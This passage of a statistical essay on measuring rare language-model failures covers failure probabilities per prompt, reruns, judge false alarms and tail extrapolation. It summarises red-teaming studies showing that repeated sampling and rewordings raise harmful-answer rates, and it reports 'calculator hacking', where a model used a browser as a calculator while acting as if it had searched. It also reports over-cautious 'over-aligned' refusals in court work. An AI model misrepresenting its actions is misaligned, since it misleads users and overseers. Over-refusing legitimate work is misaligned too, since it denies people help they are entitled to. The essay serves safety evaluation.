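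An engineer who replays the failed use 1,000 times with its recorded seed has fixed the initial condition as well. All 1,000 replays will fail, but each one repeats the same cell of the grid. The failure is reproducible, so it meets Popper's demand as evidence against "never fails". But a stated p(x) is a claim about what happens when the seed varies, so the replays don't show a reproducible deviation from it. Reporting a 100% failure rate for the prompt from these replays would be a mistake.

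### What the failed answer's own probability can refute

An operator who has the model's weights can learn more from the failure than that p(x) is above zero. Multiplying the token probabilities gives P(y | x), the probability of the exact answer y that failed. Since p(x) is the sum of the probabilities of all failing answers, it can't be smaller than any one of them:

p(x) >= P(y | x)

Herbold and Lemmerich likewise calculate the probability of a group of outputs, such as all answers with the same meaning, by adding up the probabilities of its members. Finding more members can only increase this sum, so the inequality holds even if we never find another failing answer.

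Suppose the developer claims that every prompt has a failure probability of at most 10^-6. The model then falsely answers "Yes" when a user asks whether a backup succeeded, and the operator calculates that this one-word answer had a probability of 10^-3. The developer's claim is false, because p(x) for this prompt is at least 1,000 times the claimed maximum. The operator doesn't need to choose a threshold, wait for a second failure or run the model again.

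This result is much stronger than counting could give. The model would have failed eventually even if the claim had been true, so a failure alone was compatible with the claim. The operator could have refuted the claim before the failure by calculating the probability of "Yes" as soon as the question arrived. The failure was useful because it showed the operator which answer's probability to calculate, out of far more possible answers than anyone could check.

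The refutation depends on the judge being right that the backup failed, and on the draws following the computed probabilities. The failure slightly supports the second assumption, since it shows that the generator can produce the numbers that lead to "Yes".

Even a calculation that refutes the claim about every prompt may leave the average failure rate, R, untouched. This prompt contributes w(x) p(x) to the average, where w(x) is its share of all uses, so

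R >= w(x) P(y | x)

If the backup question makes up more than one in 1,000 uses, R must be higher than 10^-6, and the stated average is wrong as well. If it makes up only one use in a million, it adds at least 10^-9 to R, which is consistent with a rate of one per million. To refute the average, the operator needs to know how often people send the prompt, and nobody can learn that from the model's weights.

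For long answers, the lower bound on p(x) is usually too low to be useful. If a failing answer has 100 tokens whose probabilities have a geometric mean of 0.8, the probability of the whole answer is 0.8^100, or about 2 × 10^-10. A bound this low is compatible with the claim that p(x) is at most 10^-6, and with much stricter claims. If 0.8 is the ordinary average instead, the probability of the answer is the same or lower.

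| Average probability of a token | Probability of a 100-token answer | Longest answer that can refute p(x) <= 10^-6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 × 10^-31 | 19 tokens |
| 0.8 | 2 × 10^-10 | 61 tokens |
| 0.95 | 0.006 | 269 tokens |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 1,374 tokens |

The method therefore works for short answers and for longer ones that the model produces with high probability. A long answer whose sentences could each be phrased in many equally good ways has a tiny probability even if the model nearly always fails on the prompt, because the failures are divided among many different texts.

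Sometimes the operator can improve the bound by using only the beginning of the answer. Suppose the first token of a failing answer has a probability of 0.001, and each of the other 99 has a probability of 0.8. The whole answer then has a probability of about 2.5 × 10^-13. But if the first five tokens state the falsehood, and the judge counts every answer that begins with them as a failure, p(x) is at least the probability of those five tokens, which is 0.001 × 0.8^4, or about 4 × 10^-4. That is high enough to refute the claim. Herbold and Lemmerich's framework includes a similar "prefix filter", which fixes the beginning of a text and allows any continuation. The bound doesn't hold if the model might later correct itself and the judge would accept the correction.

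With nucleus sampling, even an operator without the weights can sometimes derive a useful lower bound on a token's probability. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. If a token survives the cutoff, the tokens more probable than it have a total probability below 0.9, so the surviving token and those ranked below it have a total above 0.1. There are at most 50,000 of them, and none is more probable than the surviving token, so its probability must be greater than 0.1/50,000, or 2 × 10^-6.

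If an answer fails because of its first token alone, observing the failure once under these settings shows that p(x) is above 2 × 10^-6. This refutes the claim that every prompt has a failure probability of at most 10^-6, and it requires no access to the model's probabilities. If the failure depends on two tokens, the same argument guarantees only that p(x) is above about 4 × 10^-12, so the argument is rarely useful for longer answers.

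### A million uses with repeated prompts

The table at the start of this section is based on the assumption that the uses are independent. But a million uses may involve far fewer distinct prompts, and then how much evidence one failure provides depends on how p(x) varies between prompts.

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 prompts independently from the whole population and runs each one 1,000 times with fresh seeds, for a total of a million uses. R is 10^-6 in the even, mixed and concentrated cases, so the expected number of failures is one in each case. But the probability of seeing any failure differs greatly between the three.

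In the even case, every use has the same failure probability of 10^-6, so repeating the prompts makes no difference. The probability of at least one failure in a million uses is 1 - (1 - 10^-6)^1,000,000, or about 0.63.

In the mixed case, each prompt the tester draws has a probability of 10^-3 of being dangerous. A dangerous prompt fails at least once in 1,000 runs with a probability of 1 - 0.999^1,000, or 0.63. Each prompt therefore has a probability of about 0.00063 of being dangerous and failing during the test. The probability that at least one of 1,000 prompts fails is 1 - (1 - 0.00063)^1,000, or 0.47.

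In the concentrated case, one prompt in a million always fails and the rest never do. The tester sees a failure only if one of the 1,000 prompts is bad, which has a probability of 0.001. A bad prompt fails on all 1,000 of its runs, so the tester would then see at least 1,000 failures. The expected number of failures is still one (0.001 × 1,000).

We can compare this with two other ways to spend a million uses.

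| How the tester spends a million uses | Even | Mixed | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 prompts, once each | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 prompts, 1,000 times each | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.001 |
| 1 prompt, 1,000,000 times | 0.63 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

The figures are the probabilities of seeing at least one failure. With 1,000 prompts run 1,000 times each and R fixed at 10^-6, the even case gives the highest probability of all the ways to distribute the failures over the prompts, and the concentrated case gives the lowest.

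In the concentrated case, the first run of a prompt shows what all later runs will do. The other 999 runs add no information, so the tester has made only 1,000 independent trials, not a million. At a rate of one per million, the probability of a failure in 1,000 trials is about 0.1%. A tester with a 1% threshold would therefore reject the stated rate in the concentrated case, but would not reject it over a first failure in the even case.

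Comparing the stated rate with a higher one gives the same result. Suppose the higher rate is 10^-3. If the failures are concentrated, one prompt in 1,000 always fails, and the tester has a probability of 0.63 of drawing at least one such prompt. Seeing a failure is then about 630 times as probable as it would be at the stated rate. If the failures are spread evenly, at least one failure is practically certain at 10^-3, compared with a probability of 0.63 at the stated rate. Seeing a failure is then only about 1.6 times as probable at the higher rate, so it hardly favors either rate.

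But a tester seldom knows in advance how the failures are distributed. The failure counts against the combination of the stated rate and the assumption that failures are concentrated, so the tester can keep the rate and give up the assumption. The tester has to give it up if any other run of the same prompt did not fail. If a developer states only the average rate, the probability of a failure in this test could be anywhere between 0.001 and 0.63, so the tester can't say how much one failure should count against that rate.

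The absence of failures is also less informative when prompts repeat. Suppose the true rate is 10^-5, ten times the rate the developer states. In the even case, the probability of seeing no failures in a million uses would be only about 0.00005, so a clean log would be good evidence against the higher rate. In the concentrated case, if the million uses were 1,000 prompts run 1,000 times each, that probability would be 0.99, so a clean log would be almost no evidence against it.

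Popper held that evidence supports a hypothesis only if it comes from a sincere attempt to refute it. By that standard, the million runs are a severe test of the stated rate if failures are spread evenly over the prompts, and a very weak one if they are concentrated. A tester who wants to check the average rate without knowing how failures are distributed should run a million different prompts once each. If the true rate were 10^-5, the probability of seeing no failures would then be about 0.00005 in all three cases.

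## What does running the failing prompt again show?

An operator who finds a failed answer in a log can send the same prompt again with a fresh seed. The probability that the prompt fails again is the *repeat probability*. If the average failure rate, R, is one per million, the repeat probability is also one per million only if every prompt is equally likely to fail. Otherwise it is higher, because the failures in a log come disproportionately from prompts that fail more often than average.

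### Deriving the repeat probability

Class sizes show the same effect. Suppose a school has one class of 10 pupils and one of 90. The average class has 50 pupils, but if we pick a pupil at random, the expected size of that pupil's class is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 90 = 82. Picking a failure from a log is like picking a pupil, because a prompt that fails more often has more failures in the log.

Prompt x makes up a share w(x) of all uses and fails with probability p(x), so its share of all failures is w(x)p(x)/R. It then fails again under a fresh seed with probability p(x). Adding this up over all prompts gives

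repeat probability = sum over x of [w(x) p(x)/R] × p(x) = E[p^2]/E[p]

where E is the average over uses, so that E[p] = R. Since E[p^2] equals R^2 plus the variance of p, we can also write

repeat probability = R + Var(p)/R

In the school, the variance of the class sizes is 1,600, and 50 + 1,600/50 is again 82.

In the even case, p doesn't vary, so the repeat probability is R, or 10^-6. In the mixed case, one prompt in 1,000 has p = 10^-3, so E[p^2] is 10^-3 × 10^-6 = 10^-9, and dividing by R gives a repeat probability of 10^-3. In the concentrated case, E[p^2] and E[p] are both 10^-6, so the repeat probability is 1. Every other way of distributing the failures gives a value between 10^-6 and 1.

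Prompts that never fail have no effect on the repeat probability. If a deployment gains 999 requests that never fail for every request it already had, R falls by a factor of 1,000, but the failures still come from the same prompts and repeat just as often. So a very low R is no reason to expect that a failure won't repeat.

On the frequency reading, the repeat probability is the share of reruns that fail in a long series of operators who each rerun one failed prompt once. On the propensity reading, each prompt x has its own tendency to fail, p(x), and the repeat probability is only an average of these tendencies. If half the failures come from prompts with p(x) = 1 and half from prompts with p(x) = 10^-6, the repeat probability is about 0.5, although no prompt has a 0.5 tendency to fail.

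The formula also assumes that the failure came from an ordinary log, not from rerunning each prompt until it failed. Suppose a tester has equal numbers of prompts with p = 1 and p = 10^-3. If each prompt is run once, nearly all the failures come from the first group, and the repeat probability is 0.999. If each prompt is run until it fails, both groups produce the same number of failures, and the repeat probability is about 0.5. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), prompts that had already produced a harmful answer did so again in about 15% to 46% of new samples at temperature 1, depending on the model.

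We can estimate a repeat probability from a few runs per prompt. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) reports three runs for each combination of prompt and model, and counts how many failed by being "over-aligned", roughly meaning too cautious for the work of a criminal court. Of every 1,000 combinations, 811 never failed, 82 failed once, 47 failed twice and 60 failed all three times. That makes 356 failures in 3,000 runs, or about 12%. If we pick one of the 356 at random and look at another run of the same combination, the probability that it also failed is about 64%. Part of this difference may arise because the figures pool five models, some of which may be more cautious than others on every prompt. The paper describes over-alignment as a propensity rather than a fixed property of a request, since more combinations failed once than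 failed all three times.

### A smooth spread of failure probabilities

In the three invented cases, p(x) takes at most two values. A *Beta distribution* spreads it smoothly between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, a and b, and its density at p is proportional to

p^(a-1) × (1-p)^(b-1)

The mean of a beta distribution is a/(a + b), so with a = 0.001 and b = 999 it is about 10^-6, as in the other cases. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives the standard rule for updating this distribution. After k failures in n runs of one prompt, a becomes a + k and b becomes b + n - k. One failure in one run changes a from 0.001 to 1.001 and leaves b at 999, so the mean rises to 1.001/1,000.001. This makes the repeat probability about 10^-3, a thousand times R.

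About 0.6% of the prompts in this example have a p(x) above 10^-6 and produce 99.9% of the failures. Once a prompt has failed, there is an 80% probability that its p(x) is between about 0.0001 and 0.0023. Most other prompts almost never fail. Half of them have a p(x) below 10^-300, which is effectively zero for any service with 32-bit seeds.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied the spread in real models using data from two earlier projects. In one, the small open Pythia models made 10,000 attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems. In the other, attackers made up to 10,000 attempts to get a harmful answer to each of 159 requests from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An attack succeeds when the model fails, so the success rate of a single attempt corresponds roughly to p(x), although the attackers also altered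 the prompt between attempts.

If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, the probability that k independent attempts all fail is (1 - p)^k, which shrinks exponentially. But the average over all requests shrank much more slowly, roughly in proportion to k^-c for a constant c. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, this happens exactly when the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(c-1). Their fitted values of c ranged from 0.19 to 0.37 for the mathematics problems and from 0.26 to 0.49 for the attacks. Since c is below 1, the density rises steeply as p approaches zero, so many requests have a tiny p. If c = 0.3, making ten times as many attempts only halves the share of requests that have never succeeded. Llama 3 8B was an exception, because every request succeeded within the permitted attempts and the values of p did not cluster near zero.

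A Beta distribution has the same shape near zero, with its parameter a in place of c. The value of 0.001 in the invented example is far more extreme than anything in these data. If c = 0.3 and the density keeps this shape up to a maximum p of 0.1, R is about 0.023 and the repeat probability is about 0.057, only 2.4 times as high. So the concentration near zero doesn't by itself make failures repeat much more often than average. But the 159 requests were all harmful. If such requests make up one use in 1,000 and the other uses never fail, R falls to 0.000023 while the repeat probability stays at 0.057.

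The shape is less certain at the lowest probabilities. Ten thousand attempts can't distinguish a p of 10^-6 from one of 10^-9, so the fitted curve there is partly extrapolated. Schaeffer and colleagues also suspect that benchmark designers create some of the spread by choosing problems of varied difficulty. They needed an extra parameter for the maximum p, since many models never had a p above 0.1 or even 0.01 on any problem. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that a single Beta distribution could not describe its results, because some requests succeeded on nearly every draw and many others only rarely.

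### Same prompt, same seed

The simplest rerun uses the recorded prompt, settings and seed. If it produces the same failed answer, the record is complete, and an engineer can reproduce the failure as often as needed to study it. The match shows nothing about other seeds.

If the rerun gives a different answer, the original failure still happened, but something in the computation has changed or is missing from the record. The operator may have updated the model or its standing instructions, or the batch size may have been different.

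A good answer on such a replay is weak evidence that the failure was a fluke. Suppose the false statement began at the 40th token, but the replay chose a different token at the 10th. The model was then continuing a different text, so the operator learns about as much from the replay as from one run with a new seed. The operator can compare the two answers token by token to find where they first differ.

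### Same prompt, new seeds

Running the prompt many times with fresh seeds estimates p(x). With 3,000 reruns, the four deployments give very different results.

| Deployment | Repeat probability | Expected repeats in 3,000 reruns | Probability of no repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 10^-6 | 0.003 | 0.997 |
| Mixed | 10^-3 | 3 | 0.05 |
| Beta | 10^-3 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Concentrated | 1 | 3,000 | 0 |

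A single acceptable answer rules out the concentrated case. Exactly one repeat is about 50 times as probable in the mixed case as in the even case. If there is no repeat, the odds of the even case against the mixed case increase about 20-fold. The mixed and Beta deployments have the same repeat probability but different chances of a clean result, because some failed prompts in the Beta deployment have a p(x) well below 10^-3.

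A clean result also gives an upper bound on p(x). By the *rule of three*, if n runs produce no failure, p(x) is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. To derive it, we look for the value of p at which a clean result would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 - p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 - p) = ln(0.05), which is about -3. For small p, ln(1 - p) is close to -p, so p is about 3/n. For 3,000 clean reruns, the bound is 10^-3. To bring the bound down to 10^-6, the operator would need 3 million clean reruns.

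The 95% describes the method, not this prompt. If p(x) were 10^-3 or more, at most about 5% of such tests would show no failures. The probability that p(x) is below 10^-3 also depends on how p varies between prompts. In the Beta deployment, that probability is about 98% after one failure and 3,000 reruns without another.

The operator should leave the original failure out of the count, because it was the reason for choosing this prompt. Including it would give one failure in 3,001 runs and an estimated p(x) of about 0.0003, which in the even case would be more than 300 times too high.

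The judge also has to catch the failure if it recurs. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends checking how thoroughly a study looked for side effects before drawing conclusions from finding none. If a judge catches only half of all failures, 3,000 clean reruns give an upper bound on p(x) of about 2 × 10^-3 instead of 10^-3.

### Reworded prompts and fresh prompts

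Even a million reruns of the original prompt can't show whether the weakness extends to other wordings. If rewordings fail about as often as the original, the weakness probably concerns the request itself, and a filter that blocks one exact text will help little. If the original fails in 3 of 3,000 runs and many rewordings never fail in 3,000 runs each, something about the original wording matters. The operator might then change one part of the prompt at a time to find the phrase responsible.

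Suppose an operator writes 30 rewordings, runs each one 100 times and sees no failures. If all 30 have the same p, the 3,000 runs without a failure give an upper bound on p of 10^-3. If each possible rewording either always fails or never fails, the 3,000 runs amount to only 30 independent trials. Carter and Woolson (2004) give an exact bound for such small samples, 1 - 0.05^(1/n), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*. With n = 30, up to 9.5% of possible rewordings could still fail every time. Carter and Woolson wrote about small drug trials, and they warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a few patients had no bad reactions.

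Even this bound covers only wordings like those the operator wrote. Users may ask for the same thing in ways the operator didn't think of.

To estimate R, the operator needs fresh prompts from the whole population of uses. By rerunning the failed prompt, the operator can learn how likely it is to fail for the next person who sends it, but not how many people will send it. By the rule of three, 3 million uses without a failure, with independently drawn prompts, would put an upper bound of 10^-6 on R.

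In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used this approach at OpenAI. They took a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations, cut each off after a user's message and had a new model write the next answer. They used the share of bad answers to forecast the rate after release, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. They note that a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. The probability of seeing at least one is about 10%.

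### False alarms from the judge

Before rerunning anything, the operator should check the original answer again, because the judge may have been wrong. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a formula that relates the share of answers a judge flags to the true failure rate:

flagged share = FPR + (TPR - FPR) × R

FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of acceptable answers that the judge flags. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real failures that it flags. Suppose R is 10^-6 and the judge flags every failure but also 1% of acceptable answers. A million uses then produce about 10,001 flags, of which one is real. Even if the judge flags only one in a million acceptable answers, about half of its flags are wrong.

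Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, describe this problem at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. Over six months, its automated judges flagged about 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations. A second language model re-examined every flag and did not confirm 94% of them, though some of those may have been real failures that it missed. In another incident, a vendor upgraded the model behind one judge, and this cut the share of answers that passed a factual accuracy check from 97% to 11% in a day, although the answers had not become worse.

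False alarms by the judge can make reruns misleading whether or not the flag recurs. If the judge made an isolated mistake, 3,000 reruns may produce no flags, and the operator may record a very rare failure that never happened. If the judge instead wrongly flags 1% of answers to this prompt, the reruns will produce about 30 flags, which looks like a p(x) of 10^-2.

MagicSchool now runs most of its judges several times on each answer and flags a failure only if every run finds one. Together with revised instructions and a better choice of judge models, this raised the share of correct flags from 0.6% to 49% on a set of artificial test cases. Rohlfs and colleagues checked that the new judges still caught all 570 obvious failures in a separate set. But repeating a judge helps only when its errors vary from run to run. If it labels a joke a threat every time, a person or a different judge has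 to check the answer.

### Conversations and tools

For a long conversation, the operator must decide where the rerun starts. Suppose the model makes a small mistake early on with probability 0.01, and after that mistake its last answer fails with probability 0.1. Without the mistake, the last answer never fails. Rerunning only the last answer, with the mistake still in the conversation, gives a failure rate of 0.1. Restarting from the first message gives 0.001, even if the user's messages stay the same. Both figures are correct, but they apply to different prompts, because in the first rerun the model's earlier answers are part of x.

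Tool outputs are part of x too. A website may have changed since the failure, or a service that was down may be working again. If the outage led to the failure, a rerun without it tests a different prompt and may make p(x) look tiny when it isn't.

Williams and colleagues found that such differences can matter a great deal. They forecast that GPT-5.4 would show "calculator hacking" in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers. In this behavior, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The rate after release was 35.2 per 100,000, or 21 times the forecast. To find the cause of such errors, they also had GPT-5.4 answer again in conversations from its own real use. Since the model and the conversations were unchanged, any remaining gap had to come mainly from the test environment. Most of the largest errors came from there, and the main suspected cause was a difference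 in the software that generated the answers, which OpenAI has since corrected.

If a gap of this size affected a single prompt with a true p(x) of 10^-3, reruns would fail at a rate of about 5 × 10^-5. The probability of no repeat in 3,000 reruns would then be 87% instead of 5%. An operator who applied the rule of three would usually report an upper bound of 10^-3 and would see no sign that the environment was wrong.

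Restoring the environment exactly is often impossible, and rerunning on live systems can be dangerous, since a model that deleted files once might do it again. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model imitate the tools, with access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a collection of earlier tool responses, and read-only network services. They then asked a separate model to pick the real session from pairs of real and simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one in 11.6% of pairs when the simulator lacked this extra information, and in 49.5%, close to chance, when the simulator had all of it. For OpenAI's internal coding sessions, rerunning the same model in this environment also produced rates of bad behavior similar to the real ones. This supports using reruns to estimate average rates, but an individual failure may depend on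 a detail that the simulation gets wrong.

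## How are failure probabilities spread over prompts in real models?

To find out how the failure probability p(x) varies between prompts, researchers have to run many prompts thousands of times each. They have done this mostly with small models and with requests that a model should refuse. In these tests, p(x) differed by many orders of magnitude between requests, and sometimes between two wordings of the same request.

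### Ten thousand answers per request

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Rico Angell and colleagues sent five small open models 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a public collection of harmful requests, without any trick to get around the models' training. Each model answered every request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at temperature 1. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and answers that scored 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

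| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, greedy decoding | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of requests with a harmful answer rose from 5 to about 232 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 1 to 56 for Olmo-3-7B. In the concentrated case, each request would always fail or never fail, so sampling 10,000 answers per request would find no more requests with a harmful answer than sampling one answer per request.

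The requests don't share a single failure probability either. If they did, the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B would require 1 - (1 - p)^10,000 = 0.74, so p would be about 1.3 × 10^-4, and drawing 100 answers per request would turn up a harmful one for about 1.3% of requests. When Angell and colleagues did this with a subset of 100 requests, they found one for 11%. The same calculation gives 1% for Qwen2.5-7B, where they observed 17%, and 0.3% for Phi-4, where they observed 5%. Some requests must therefore fail much more often than others.

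The judge's mistakes could explain part of the rise. If it wrongly flagged one in 7,400 acceptable answers, a model that never failed would still appear to give at least one harmful answer to 74% of requests. But the same judge flagged at least one answer to only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, so it can't have wrongly flagged much more than one in 50,000 of that model's answers. If it was equally accurate for the other models, its mistakes explain only a small part of the 74%. Its accuracy may have differed, though, because one model's partial refusals can be harder to judge than another's outright refusals.

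Tests with few answers per prompt miss most of this. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) describes a test that ran 876 harmful prompts at four temperatures with five seeds each, so each model gave 20 answers per prompt. A prompt with p(x) = 10^-3 at every temperature would show no failure in 98% of such tests.

### Estimating p(x) with fewer answers

Ten thousand answers to each of 313 requests amount to 3.13 million runs per model. Angell and colleagues reduced this number with importance sampling, which Wu and Hilton had applied to the choice of prompts. Here the prompt stays fixed, and the answers come from a variant of the model that produces harmful ones more often. Each harmful answer then counts for less, to correct for the variant's higher failure rate:

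estimate of p(x) = (1/k) × sum over i of h(y_i) × P(y_i | x)/Q(y_i | x)

Here y_1, ..., y_k are the variant's answers, and h(y_i) is 1 if the judge labels the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. P and Q are the probabilities that the original model and the variant give that answer. The variant produces an answer y with probability Q(y | x), so averaging over its answers cancels the Q in the denominator. The estimate therefore averages to the sum of P(y | x) over all harmful answers, which is p(x).

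Suppose the variant gives a harmful answer 20% of the time, and each of those answers is 2,000 times as probable for the variant as for the original. Out of 500 answers from the variant, about 100 are harmful, and each has a weight of 1/2,000. The estimated probability that the original gives a harmful answer is therefore (100 × 1/2,000)/500 = 10^-4. If the 500 answers came from the original instead, there would be a 95% probability that none were harmful.

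The method works badly if the variant fails in different ways from the original. Suppose the original gives another kind of harmful answer with probability 10^-4, and the variant gives it with probability 10^-6. Such an answer has a weight of 100, but only about one in 2,000 sets of 500 draws from the variant would include one. The estimate is then too low almost every time, and far too high when the answer does appear. Angell and colleagues therefore compared many variants and used the one that should make the estimates vary least.

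Their estimates from 1,000 answers generally agreed with plain counts from 10,000. They report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer answers overall, with the largest saving for the rarest failures. It also worked for flattery and invented facts, which they tested on two models with 20 leading but harmless questions for each. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model.

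The agreement provides little evidence about very small probabilities. Even a request with p(x) = 10^-3 produces only about 10 harmful answers in 10,000, so a plain count of 10 is compatible with a p(x) anywhere from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. The comparison also left out requests for which the plain count was zero. Estimates far below 10^-4 therefore depend on the assumption that the variant's samples included the main ways the original fails.

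### The same request in other words

Angell and colleagues also used another model, Grok-3, to write 25 rewordings of each request, without asking it to make them more effective. It refused to reword four, which left 309 requests and 7,725 rewordings. The rewordings generally kept the original meaning, but many had a p(x) that differed by orders of magnitude.

For one request, Phi-4's estimated failure probability rose from 5 × 10^-12 for the original wording to 1.5 × 10^-3 for the most harmful rewording, a factor of 300 million. For the same request, Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 1.4 × 10^-7 to 1.4 × 10^-3, a factor of 10,000.

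These examples show the highest of 25 values, so a typical rewording changes p(x) less. The figure of 5 × 10^-12 is also far too small to check by counting. Plain sampling gives firmer evidence. With 100 answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests in their original wording and to 61% in the wording with the highest estimate. For Phi-4, the share rose from 5% to 31%.

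The choice of reference class therefore has to take wording into account. In the Phi-4 example, if people use the original wording and its 25 rewordings equally often, the failure rate for the request as a whole is at least 1.5 × 10^-3/26, or about 6 × 10^-5. An estimate based only on the original wording could be too low by a factor of ten million. On the propensity reading, each wording has its own tendency to fail.

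### Three measures of risk

A developer can test far fewer prompts than users will send. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, expect behavior that nobody saw during development to become prominent once many people use a model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, by Erik Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tries to predict such behavior from a small test. It uses the elicitation probability, which is p(x) for the behavior the tester is looking for, to define three measures for n prompts.

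*Worst-query risk* is the highest p(x) among the n prompts. *Behavior frequency* is the share of prompts whose p(x) exceeds a chosen threshold. *Aggregate risk* is the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each of the n prompts once:

aggregate risk = 1 - (1 - p(x_1)) × (1 - p(x_2)) × ... × (1 - p(x_n))

The table applies them to a million prompts drawn at random in the three invented cases, with a threshold of 10^-4 for the behavior frequency.

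| Case | Worst-query risk | Behavior frequency | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 10^-6 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Mixed | 10^-3 | 10^-3 | 0.63 |
| Concentrated | 1 if a bad prompt is among them, otherwise 0 | 10^-6 | 0.63 on average |

Aggregate risk fits the frequency reading, because it depends on how many failures to expect in a series of uses. On average, it is 1 - (1 - R)^n, so for a given n it is the same for all deployments with the same R. Worst-query risk fits the propensity reading, because it is the strongest tendency to fail among the prompts. Behavior frequency combines the two readings, because it is how often people send prompts with a strong tendency to fail.

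### Extrapolating from the top ten

Jones and colleagues convert each p(x) into a score:

score = -ln(-ln p(x))

A higher p(x) gives a higher score. The method assumes that, among the highest-scoring prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. It fits the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to prompts too rare to appear there. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies extremes such as record floods, gives reasons to expect such a line for many distributions, but not all.

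Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has a p(x) above 10^-6, and one in 1,000 has a p(x) above 10^-4. The exponent is multiplied by two thirds when prompts become ten times rarer, and on a straight line this repeats with every further factor of ten. One prompt in 10,000 should then have a p(x) above 10^-2.7, or 0.002, and one in 100,000 a p(x) above 10^-1.8, or 0.017. A developer who saw no failures in the test could still predict that some users would find a prompt that fails about once in 60 tries.

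Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance, and the researchers used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The predictions were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. They were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so a minority must have missed by much more. A simpler method, which assumed that the scores follow a bell curve, was wrong by 2.4 orders of magnitude on average. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

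Predictions from 1,000 prompts were off by a factor of about 20 on average for aggregate risk and about six for behavior frequency. Jones and colleagues also found that aggregate risk could be high even when no single prompt had a high p(x), as in the even and mixed cases.

Most of these tests used a proxy for p(x), such as the probability of a single harmful sentence chosen in advance. The model can compute this in one pass, but it is only a lower bound on p(x), because many other sentences can contain the same information. Another proxy was the probability of a key word given the beginning of that sentence, which matters only if the user can write the start of the model's answer. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 answers per prompt and checked whether the key word appeared anywhere. This is closer to p(x), although a refusal that mentions the word would also count.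 The predictions in this smaller test, for at most 10,000 prompts, were wrong by only 0.17 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 1.5.

Newer models have long since replaced the ones in these tests, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, but researchers still use the method. Angell and colleagues, as well as Parulekar and Liu, suggest using their own estimates as its input instead of proxies. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) got a less favorable result in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They applied the method to eleven newer open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, using real prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that the answer began with an offensive word, and the method underestimated the worst case for all eleven models.

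Schwarzer and Niekum explain how this can happen even if the test and deployment prompts come from the same population. If one kind of prompt is rare and much more dangerous than the rest, a small test will probably contain none of it, and the line will describe only the other prompts. In the mixed case, a test of 100 prompts would contain none of the dangerous kind about 90% of the time. Every measured p(x) would then be zero, leaving nothing to extrapolate. Jones and colleagues generated all the prompts for each substance by giving one language model one set of instructions, so the prompts were probably more alike than real prompts.

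### Which of the three cases?

The mixed case is the closest of the three invented cases to these results. The harmful requests correspond to its dangerous prompts, and most of the requests that failed did so only occasionally. But the dangerous prompts in the mixed case all have p = 10^-3, while the estimates for real requests and their rewordings range from below 10^-11 to above 0.1. A few requests also failed under greedy decoding, as prompts in the concentrated case would.

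The mixed case describes the harmful requests better than it describes a whole deployment. StrongREJECT contains only requests that a model should refuse, and nobody ran a representative sample of ordinary requests 10,000 times each. Angell and colleagues say that a typical safe prompt has a negligible probability of producing flattery or invented facts, which is why they chose leading questions. If ordinary prompts almost never fail, the mixed case is a good approximation for the deployment too. But if they all fail with a probability of 10^-6, these tests would not have detected it, and such failures could outnumber those from the dangerous prompts because ordinary prompts are so common.

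Measuring such a rate would also require a much better judge, because false alarms would otherwise outnumber the real failures.

The results also may not apply to the models that most people use. Angell and colleagues tested small models on single requests, without tools or the intermediate reasoning that many newer models write before they answer. In a long coding session, x includes every file and tool output the model has received, so hardly any two sessions have the same x. An ordinary log can't show how p(x) is spread over such sessions, because it contains each x only once. To measure the spread, researchers would have to recreate each session and run it many times.

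### When people start asking other things

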